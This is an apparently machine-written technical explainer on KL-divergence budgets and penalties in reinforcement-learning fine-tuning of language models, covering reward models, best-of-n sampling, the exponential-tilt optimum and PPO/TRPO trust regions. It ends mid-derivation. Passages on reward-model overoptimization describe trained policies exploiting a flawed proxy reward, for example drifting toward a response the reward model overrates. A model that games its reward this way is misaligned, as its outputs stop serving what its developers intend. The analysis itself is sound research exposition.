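# Why language models fine-tuned under a KL limit use all the divergence they are allowed, and what the limit prevents

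## What is a KL budget, and how is one set?

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages in training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring function grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Enough of this training can change the model a lot, so developers often limit the change. They usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A KL budget, written K, is the largest KL divergence from a fixed starting model that the training allows.

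### The policy, the reference policy and the reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it as π(y|x).

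The reference policy, π_ref, is a second model, with frozen parameters, from which divergence is measured. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Their reference was a model that had already been trained to predict the next token in human-written summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Such a model is still the common choice, though Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also be used.

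For a mathematics problem, the score can come from a program that checks the answer. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No program can check whether a summary is good, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by collecting human judgements and fitting a reward model to them. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers pairs of summaries and trained the reward model to minimise the loss −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other)), where σ is the logistic function. Under this loss, a lead of 1 in reward predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

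A reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons (roughly 64,000 in the summarisation work) and will be wrong somewhere. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which training maximises, from the gold reward, which represents true quality in an experiment and which training never uses directly. Human judgement is the obvious gold standard, but it is expensive to collect at every stage of every run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and could then measure both scores at any point. The drawback is that "gold" in such experiments means agreement with another model, which has errors of its own.

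### Divergence, in nats

The KL divergence of a policy from its reference is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy. Training raises the probability of A to 0.9 and lowers that of B to 0.1. The log ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

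If training continued until the model always produced A, the divergence would reach ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is the most that favouring A could add. If the reference had given A a probability of only 0.01, the divergence would have reached ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The rarer a response is under the reference, the more divergence it takes to make it common, and giving any probability to a response that the reference never produces makes the divergence infinite.

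The direction of the comparison also matters. Swapping the two distributions in the example changes the result from 0.368 to 0.511. Because the average is taken over the new policy's own responses, a response the policy has stopped producing adds almost nothing to the total, however common it was before. In practice, researchers also average over prompts, so an overall figure of 10 nats can include 30 on some prompts and almost none on others.

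For a response of many tokens the divergence breaks up neatly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the model as a product over tokens, as above, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The chain rule follows:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the response before position t. To estimate the KL divergence, we have the trained policy write many responses. For each response, we compute the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, given the same preceding text, and add up the results. We then average these totals over all the responses.

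A divergence in nats for a whole response means little without the response's length. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, the policy wrote 24-token continuations with a divergence of 10 nats, or about 0.42 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token response, the same 10 nats would average 0.01 nats per token, though the divergence need not be spread evenly.

### Caps, penalties, controllers and stopping

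The simplest limit to state is a hard cap, where training maximises the expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. This form suits theory, but few training runs enforce it directly. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a rough version, discarding every run with a final KL divergence above 20 because larger values had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

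Much more common is a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

and, averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β is an exchange rate, the amount of reward that one nat must earn to be worth spending. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 over the reference policy's responses, so the β of 0.1 that they used for summarising news articles priced each nat at a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. For Reddit posts they used 0.03. In token-level code, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while each token bears its own share of the penalty.

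A fixed β fixes the price and leaves the quantity open. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their remedy was to choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t, π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + K_β e_t)

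The error e_t is the gap between the current divergence and the target, as a fraction of the target. The clip function limits it to 20% in either direction, so that one extreme measurement cannot change β too much. The gain K_β, which is unrelated to the budget K, sets how strongly β responds to the error. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1. If the target is 10 nats and the current divergence is 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can rise in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates. The team called this a "log-space proportional controller" because each update multiplies β rather than adding to it. They set the target to 6 nats for a task that rewarded vivid description and 10 nats for one that rewarded positive sentiment.

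The controller raises β when the divergence is above target and lowers it when the divergence is below, which reduces the penalty for moving further from the reference model. If a run ends at 10 nats under a controller set to 10, the controller steered it there, so the final divergence is poor evidence of how far the policy would have moved under another kind of limit.

The last method is to choose when to stop training. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, and the divergence rose steadily throughout training. When that happens, you can set the divergence by stopping at a chosen point or by picking an earlier checkpoint afterwards.

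Unlike a KL budget, a trust region, such as the one in the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm, limits how far a single update can move the policy from its own recent version.

### Best-of-n, a yardstick without training

One way of raising the reward involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure as a whole is itself a policy, since it yields a distribution over responses, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the reference. Stiennon and colleagues gave the standard formula in a footnote:

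KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be a response's rank by reward among all responses, expressed as a fraction from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw from the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under the new density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

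For n = 64, the formula gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. For n = 1,000, it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Each doubling of n then adds only about 0.7 nats, so large divergences require too many samples to be practical. Gao and colleagues reached about 10 nats with n = 60,000, and reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact for some years. The derivation above assumes a continuous range of ranks, which in effect means that the same response never turns up twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, but the divergence cannot exceed ln 2.

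| n | Formula (nats) | True divergence with two equally likely outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

For long free text, the correction is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues bound the formula's error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the highest probability that the reference model gives to any single response. If no response has a probability above one in ten billion, the formula at n = 1,000 is off by at most 0.0002 nats. When there are few possible outputs, as with multiple-choice answers, the formula can be badly wrong. Newer work takes the correction into account. For example, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning for image generators, states that the divergence is "at most" the formula's value.

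### What the limit was meant to do

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL term to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model is reliable, at best, only on text similar to what people labelled. In their simpler experiments, all of that text came from the reference policy, so a policy that stayed near the reference kept producing similar text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the same reason, but staying near the reference was a less exact way of staying near their labelled data, because labellers had compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the original human authors. How well divergence from the reference approximates distance from the labelled data therefore depends on where that data came from.

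The other aim was to keep the text fluent and varied. In the style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. Both OpenAI teams also described the term as an entropy bonus, meaning that it favours a policy that varies its answers over one that settles on a single kind. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made this argument precise in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* by showing that, without a KL term, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They cite repetition and lost fluency in reward-trained systems for translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks as signs of this collapse.

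Korbak and colleagues stress that the collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A better reward model therefore weakens the case for using a limit to guard against errors in the reward, but not the case for using one to preserve variety. Beirami and colleagues later added another reason for a limit, since they take a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept the abilities it had before fine-tuning.

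### Which forms are in use in 2026

Practice now depends roughly on where the reward comes from. For RLHF with a learned reward model, Lambert's book describes a KL term measured from a reference policy as the most popular form of regularisation, used in most implementations as of 2026. Adaptive controllers have largely fallen out of use. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers have moved back to a small constant β, and that TRL, a widely used open-source training library, deleted its controller in a rewrite.

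Many RLVR recipes have no KL term. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes removing the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert's lecture, Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal. They found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

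Where RLVR recipes do keep a KL penalty, it is often tiny. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to stop endorsing false mathematical statements, and *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), which covers mathematics and code, both use a coefficient of 0.001. In the plain objective given earlier, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty for ten nats of divergence would cancel a gain of one percentage point in accuracy. Both papers use an algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of responses to a prompt, so the actual trade-off differs from prompt to prompt, but the order of magnitude suggests that such a small penalty does little to limit divergence.

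The type of reward does not always determine whether developers set a KL limit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training against learned judges, where one might expect a limit, but uses a default KL weight of zero and tests weights from 0.001 to 0.1 only in an extra experiment. Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy at intervals with holding it fixed while lowering β in steps. After a reset, the measured divergence starts again from zero, so a small value no longer means that the policy is close to the original model.

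Practitioners who drop the penalty still track the KL divergence from the reference, because a very large value usually points to a bug or a broken model. Lambert's lecture, for example, shows this curve for a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with β = 0.

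## Why does the best policy under a KL limit use all of it?

Although a KL budget is only a maximum, the policy with the highest expected reward uses all of it, unless the budget is large enough to reach the highest possible reward.

For example, a prompt might have four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the better responses are rarer. The mean reward under the reference policy is 0.75.

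### The maximum lies on the boundary

Expected reward is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all responses, so it is linear in the policy. If a policy follows π₁ 90% of the time and π₂ the other 10%, its expected reward is 0.9 times that of π₁ plus 0.1 times that of π₂. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence from the reference is at most the same weighted average of the two policies' divergences. Any mixture of two policies within K nats of the reference is therefore also within K nats, which makes the set of allowed policies convex.

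If a policy's divergence is below K nats and its expected reward is below the maximum, mixing in a small share of a policy that always gives a top-reward response raises the expected reward. If the share is small enough, the divergence stays below K, so the original policy was not the best one. The best policy must therefore have a divergence of K or reach the maximum reward.

Suppose the limit in the example is 1 nat. One policy within it has a divergence of 0.53 nats and an average reward of 1.76. Always answering D has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.00 nats, and a reward of 3. A mixture that uses the second policy 10% of the time and the first otherwise has an average reward of 1.89 and a divergence of at most 0.78 nats, so it is better than the first policy and still within the limit.

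*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this for three possible outcomes, with each policy drawn as a point in a triangle. The policies exactly 0.11 nats from the reference form a closed curve around it, and policies with equal expected reward lie on a straight line. As the line moves towards higher reward, it last touches the enclosed region at a point on the curve. The argument depends more on convexity than on anything specific to KL, and the best policy also uses all of a limit based on Rényi divergence.

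### The exponential tilt

Mixing in D shows that improvement is possible, but it is not the cheapest way to improve. To find the best policy, attach a multiplier β to the budget and a multiplier μ to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1:

L = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β [ Σ_y π(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − K ] − μ [ Σ_y π(y) − 1 ]

At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] − μ = 0

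Solving for π(y) gives the exponential tilt, with λ = 1/β:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y))

Each response's probability is multiplied by exp(λ × reward), then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. λ is chosen so that the divergence equals the budget, K.

The multiplier β also has to satisfy a condition called complementary slackness, β × (K − KL) = 0. If β is positive, KL must equal K, so the policy uses all the divergence it is allowed. If the policy uses less than K, β must be zero, because allowing more divergence would not increase the reward.

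The same result follows without multipliers. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the tilt from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. For any policy q,

KL(q ‖ π_λ) = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − λ E_q[r] + log Z

*Expanding the Decision Space of Pretrained Models through Structured Re-Decoding* (2026) applies this identity to a hard cap. Set K to the tilt's own divergence, write the identity once for q and once for the tilt, and subtract:

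E_{π_λ}[r] − E_q[r] = β × [ (K − KL(q ‖ π_ref)) + KL(q ‖ π_λ) ]

The left side is how far q's reward falls below the tilt's. The right side is β times the sum of q's unused nats and its divergence from the tilt. Neither term in the sum can be negative for a policy within the limit, so no such policy gets more reward than the tilt. In the example with K = 0.53, where β is 1, the reference policy's reward is 1.01 below the tilt's. Its unused nats account for 0.53 of that gap, and its divergence from the tilt accounts for the other 0.48.

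Yang and colleagues prove that a policy within the KL limit whose reward is within ε of the best is at most λε nats from the tilt. By the equation above, such a policy also leaves at most λε nats of the limit unused. If K = 2.37 in the example, then λ = 3, so a policy within 0.01 of the best reward leaves at most 0.03 nats unused.

The exponential tilt also solves the reverse problem of finding the smallest divergence that reaches a required reward, as Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman describes how researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modelling found it largely independently.

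Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. At λ = 1 in the example, the evidence favours D over A by a factor of e³, or about 20, which turns prior odds of 1 to 10 into posterior odds of 2 to 1. Maximising reward with a KL penalty means bringing the policy as close as possible to this posterior. On this view, fine-tuning can go wrong because the posterior is a bad target or because training fails to approximate it.

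The Bayesian reading is less natural for a hard cap. The weight given to evidence normally depends on how reliable it is, but under a cap, λ is whatever value puts the posterior K nats from the prior, regardless of how reliable the reward model is.

### What each nat buys

As λ grows from zero, the tilt moves away from the reference. Its mean reward m is the derivative of log Z with respect to λ, and the variance of the reward is the second derivative. Since the tilt's divergence equals λm − log Z,

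dm/dλ = Var(r)

dKL/dλ = m + λ Var(r) − m = λ Var(r)

Here Var(r) is the variance under the tilted policy at that λ. It is positive as long as the policy still gives some probability to responses with different rewards, so the divergence keeps rising until those differences are gone. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

dm/dKL = 1/λ = β

This is why β acts as the amount of reward deducted for each nat of divergence under a penalty. Under a hard cap, β is the reward that one more nat would add.

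| λ | β | KL (nats) | Mean reward | Probabilities of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 0.31, 0.30, 0.25, 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 0.15, 0.24, 0.32, 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.55 | 0.02, 0.07, 0.26, 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.37 | 2.84 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.13, 0.86 |
| limit | 0 | 3.00 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The returns from extra divergence diminish quickly. The first 0.12 nats raise the mean reward by 0.47, while the last 0.62 nats, from λ = 3 to the limit, add only 0.16. Because that gain is still positive, the policy with the highest expected reward under the limit uses all of it.

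### When the budget is too large to spend

The exception begins when K reaches −log p_top, where p_top is the total probability that the reference policy gives to the top-reward responses. The limit then allows a policy that gives only those responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Each of them becomes 1/p_top times as probable as before, so the divergence is log(1/p_top). In the example this is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. With a limit of 5 nats, always answering D would still be the best policy, and 2 nats would be unused.

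In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman studies the case where a checker marks each response right or wrong, and calls the reference restricted to correct responses the filtered model. This model keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses, and it has the smallest divergence from the reference of any policy that is always correct. The tilt approaches the filtered model as β falls towards zero, but any positive β leaves some probability on wrong responses.

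If several responses tie for the top reward, a budget beyond this point allows more than one best policy. A policy that gives the same correct answer every time earns as much as the filtered model, provided that the budget covers its divergence. A small KL penalty would favour the filtered model because its divergence is lower, but a budget that covers both policies does not distinguish between them.

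The reward determines how soon the exception matters. The limit becomes slack at 2.3 nats if the reference solves a problem one time in ten, and at 6.9 nats if it solves it one time in a thousand. A limit of 10 nats per prompt would be slack for any problem that the reference solves more than once in about 22,000 attempts. A learned reward model gives finely graded scores, so a single long response may have the top score. If that response has 1,000 tokens and the reference gives them an average log probability of −0.5, the limit becomes slack only at 500 nats. Limits in RLHF are far smaller, so in that case the optimal policy would use all the divergence allowed.

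### A fixed penalty stops where the reward's scale puts it

With a fixed penalty β, the best policy is still a tilt, but it diverges less than the top reward would require, stopping where expected reward rises at a rate of β per nat. In the example with β = 1, the policy diverges by 0.53 nats, while reaching the top reward would take 3.00 nats.

That stopping point depends on the units of the reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum as a shift from the reference in the log-odds between two responses, equal to their difference in reward divided by β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. In the example, it would raise the divergence from 0.53 to 1.65 nats. Under a hard cap of 0.53 nats, doubling the rewards would leave the best policy unchanged, but would double the reward gained per extra nat if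 the cap were raised slightly.

The log-odds formula also shows that the best policy under the penalty can still favour the worse of two responses, even when the reward ranks them correctly. D starts with a tenth of A's probability, so its log-odds relative to A start at −2.30. Its reward is 3 higher than A's, so it becomes more likely than A only if β is below 1.30.

If rewards have a limited range, a fixed β limits the divergence too. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the best policy must earn at least enough extra reward to cover its own:

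β × KL ≤ gain in expected reward

For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β. A second bound follows from an integral in Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, which adds up the rate of spending from the previous part:

KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀^λ τ Var_τ(r) dτ

A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the divergence is at most λ²/8, which is 0.125 nats at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the first bound is tighter and allows 10 nats. At β = 0.001, the value in some RLVR recipes, it allows 1,000. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy at that β would use almost all of the −log p_top nats possible on each solvable problem.

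Some methods choose λ to fit a budget instead. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that trains a model while it works on a single hard problem. For each starting point, the system sets λ so that the tilt uses exactly a fixed KL budget, whatever the scale of the rewards. When the researchers used a constant λ to find faster GPU code, improvements tapered off late in training. This fits the formulas above, since a constant λ moves the policy less once its samples have similar rewards. The researchers did not rule out that a tuned schedule for λ would have worked as well as the fixed budget.

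In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) adjust the multiplier while training robot policies, whose rewards come from a learned estimate of how good each action is. They argue that no fixed multiplier can both exploit a good estimate and guard against a bad one. On one simulated manipulation task, two methods with a fixed multiplier fell from over 80% success to near zero, while their method, which uses a KL budget, stayed stable. The comparison does not isolate the budget's effect, because their method also builds the multiplier into how the policy generates actions.

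### One budget shared by many prompts

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues apply the cap to each prompt separately. When training instead limits only the average over prompts, one more nat of divergence must add the same reward at the optimum on every prompt where reward can still rise. Otherwise, moving divergence from a prompt where it adds less reward to one where it adds more would raise the total. These prompts therefore share a single β, and their rewards determine how much divergence each one gets.

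Suppose the example has a second prompt with the same reference probabilities but rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the KL divergence may average at most 0.33 nats across the two prompts. The best allocation has λ = 1 for both, which gives the first prompt 0.53 nats and the second 0.12, for an average reward of 1.19. If each prompt had its own cap of 0.33 nats, the average reward would be 1.15.

The best policy uses more of the allowed divergence on prompts whose rewards vary more. When λ is small, the divergence on a prompt is roughly λ²/2 times the variance of its reward under the reference policy, so the first prompt, with four times the variance, gets about four times as many nats. On a prompt where every response gets the same reward, the policy doesn't change. While λ is small, the gain in reward grows with the square root of the divergence.

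At larger λ, the variance under the reference policy is a poor guide to how much divergence a problem uses, because the integral includes the variance along the whole tilt. For example, consider two problems with right-or-wrong rewards, one that the reference solves half the time and one that it solves 1% of the time. At λ = 1, the first uses 0.11 nats and the second 0.01. At λ = 10, the first uses 0.69 nats and the second 4.6. The easier problem starts with the greatest possible variance, but its reward can't rise further once the divergence reaches ln 2 nats, because every answer is then correct. On the harder problem, the variance grows as correct answers become common. When the problems share a large KL limit, most of the divergence can therefore go to those that the reference rarely solves.

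Training algorithms can change this allocation. Zhou and colleagues point out that GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. This magnifies rare outcomes on prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, which reduces the advantage of high-variance prompts. Other methods deliberately vary the KL limit itself, such as *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which sets it according to the difficulty of the problem.

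### Wrong rewards and imperfect training

The proof holds whether or not the reward is accurate. Suppose the reward model overrates response D, giving it a proxy reward of 3 when its gold reward is 0, and scores the other three responses accurately. The best policy under each budget is the same as before. The mean gold reward is 0.60 under the reference policy and 0.88 at 0.53 nats, but falls to 0.27 at 2.37 nats and to zero at 3.00 nats.

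*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the general rule that, as λ increases, the mean of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the current policy. Mean gold reward therefore rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive, which in this example lasts until λ is just below 1. Beyond that point, the optimal policy keeps using more of the allowed divergence because the proxy reward is still rising.

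Very little bad data can produce such an error. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The first option is compared with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third option. If it does, a reward model fitted without regularisation ranks the third option infinitely far above the first, and the policy that maximises this reward always chooses the third option, whose true reward is 0.

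The proof also concerns the optimum, which training may not reach. Training can stop early, the model may never sample the best responses, and a network cannot represent every distribution. How much of the limit trained policies use therefore has to be measured. Dymetman's work on binary rewards shows how the limits on what a network can represent can affect which policy is best. In a toy case with three correct and two incorrect responses, one candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the probability. If the network can produce only these two, the second scores higher on the penalised objective once β is below about 0.06, although the first is much closer to the filtered model.

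A policy can also use divergence on the wrong changes. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three base models on 128 mathematics problems. They computed an update from 16 responses to each problem and measured how well the resulting changes in log probability aligned with those needed for the tilt. On 48 other responses to the same problems, the alignment was about a ninth of that on the original 16. Repeated updates on a small sample can therefore use up divergence while bringing the policy little closer to the tilt. By the equation for missed reward, a policy that has used all its allowed divergence in this way still falls short of the best reward by β times its divergence from the tilt.

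## Does a limit on each update limit the total drift?

A limit on each update slows the total drift but does not cap it. The boundary proof applies to divergence from one fixed reference. Many training algorithms use a trust region around a recent version of the policy, so the reference moves as the policy changes. Over hundreds of updates, the total drift depends on the number of updates and how similar their directions are.

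### How TRPO uses its full allowance

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) aims to use a fixed amount of KL divergence at every update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced it to train simulated robots and to play Atari games. Each update tries to solve

maximise L(θ) = E[ (π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) × A(s, a) ] subject to average KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) ≤ δ

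For a language model, the state s is the prompt and the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward the action leads to than the old policy earns on average from that state.

An exact solution is too expensive, so TRPO simplifies both parts. For a small change Δ in the parameters, it replaces the objective with a straight line, L(θ_old) + gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient. It replaces the divergence with a quadratic, ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix (the second derivatives of the KL divergence). The quadratic has no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. The best direction is then v = F⁻¹g, and the step is

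Δ = √( 2δ / vᵀFv ) × v

Putting this step into the quadratic gives ½ × (2δ / vᵀFv) × vᵀFv = δ, so the proposed update uses its full allowance. Doubling the gradient doubles v but leaves Δ unchanged. The proposed step is therefore equally large whether there is a little reward left to gain or a lot.

Both approximations can be wrong, so TRPO then checks the step on the sampled data. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the algorithm shortens the step until the objective improves and the measured KL is within δ, and keeps the old policy if no step passes. Schulman and colleagues found that without this check, an occasional large step badly damaged performance.

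"Trust Region Policy Optimization" used a limit of δ = 0.01 on each update throughout, with 200 updates for the robots and 500 for Atari. It also compared TRPO with a version that had a fixed penalty instead of a fixed divergence limit. Even with its best step size, the fixed-penalty version never learned to hop or walk forward, while TRPO did. The policies started from scratch, so there was no reason to keep them near their starting point.

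TRPO's δ limits the average KL divergence per action, which for a language model means per token, so a single update with δ = 0.01 could produce 10 nats of divergence over a 1,000-token response.

### What ratio clipping leaves open

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is cheaper and far more common in language-model training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the KL constraint and clipped the ratio r = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s):

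L = E[ min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) ]

With ε = 0.2, raising a token's ratio above 1.2 no longer increases the objective if its advantage is positive, and lowering the ratio below 0.8 no longer does if its advantage is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further, but it doesn't move the ratio back toward 1.

The first PPO update on a simulated hopper robot moved the policy about 0.02 nats from the old one. Across seven robot tasks, clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.74 for the best version with a KL penalty and −0.39 for training with neither. That penalty's coefficient was adjusted to keep the divergence of each update near a target, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' controller targeted the total divergence from the reference.

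Clipping does not enforce |r − 1| ≤ ε for each token, although *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes it that way. Wang, He and colleagues showed this in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019). A clipped token contributes no gradient, but all tokens share the same parameters, so the gradient from other samples can push its ratio further out. The condition for this held in 25% to 45% of more than a million samples, depending on the task. The clipping range ended at 1.2, but ratios above 4 appeared on almost every task.

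Wang and colleagues also proved that KL can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio stays in range, because clipping ignores actions the policy did not sample. Suppose the old policy gives token A a probability of one half, B almost one half and C one in a million. If the batch contains only A, clipping would not prevent an update that swaps the probabilities of B and C and leaves A's ratio at exactly 1. The divergence at that position would be about 6.6 nats, though real updates are rarely so extreme.

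### Replacing the ratio with a divergence

Several recent methods limit a divergence directly. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that clipping is too strict with rare tokens and too loose with common ones. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, but changes the probability by only about 0.01. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the range, but changes the probability by 0.19. If all other tokens are grouped into one outcome, the KL divergences for these two changes are about 0.009 and 0.18 nats.

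The paper's method, DPPO, uses this two-way comparison to estimate the divergence at each position. It blocks a token's gradient only if the divergence is over a threshold and the update would increase the divergence. The mask still applies to individual tokens, so in principle the rest of the batch can push a token past the threshold, as in PPO.

Qi and colleagues tested DPPO on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve. DPPO reached nearly perfect training scores, while methods with no trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate. Blocking no more than 0.5% of updates was enough to keep training stable in one of the methods that had collapsed. The blocked updates were those that cut a token's probability by at least 0.5 after a below-average response.

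The choice of policy to measure divergence from also mattered. Language-model training often uses one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. When Qi and colleagues measured divergence from the gradient program's version of the old policy instead of the policy that generated the text, an otherwise stable run collapsed.

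In larger experiments, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores. DPPO's limit still applies to the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch, so a stable run can end far from the starting model. The same is true of two related methods. *BandPO* (2026) turns a divergence limit into a clipping range that varies with the token's probability, and *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proposes an approximation to a trust region that needs little compute.

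### How small updates add up

The quadratic approximation shows how much the direction of the updates matters. If F stays roughly constant, the total divergence after N updates is

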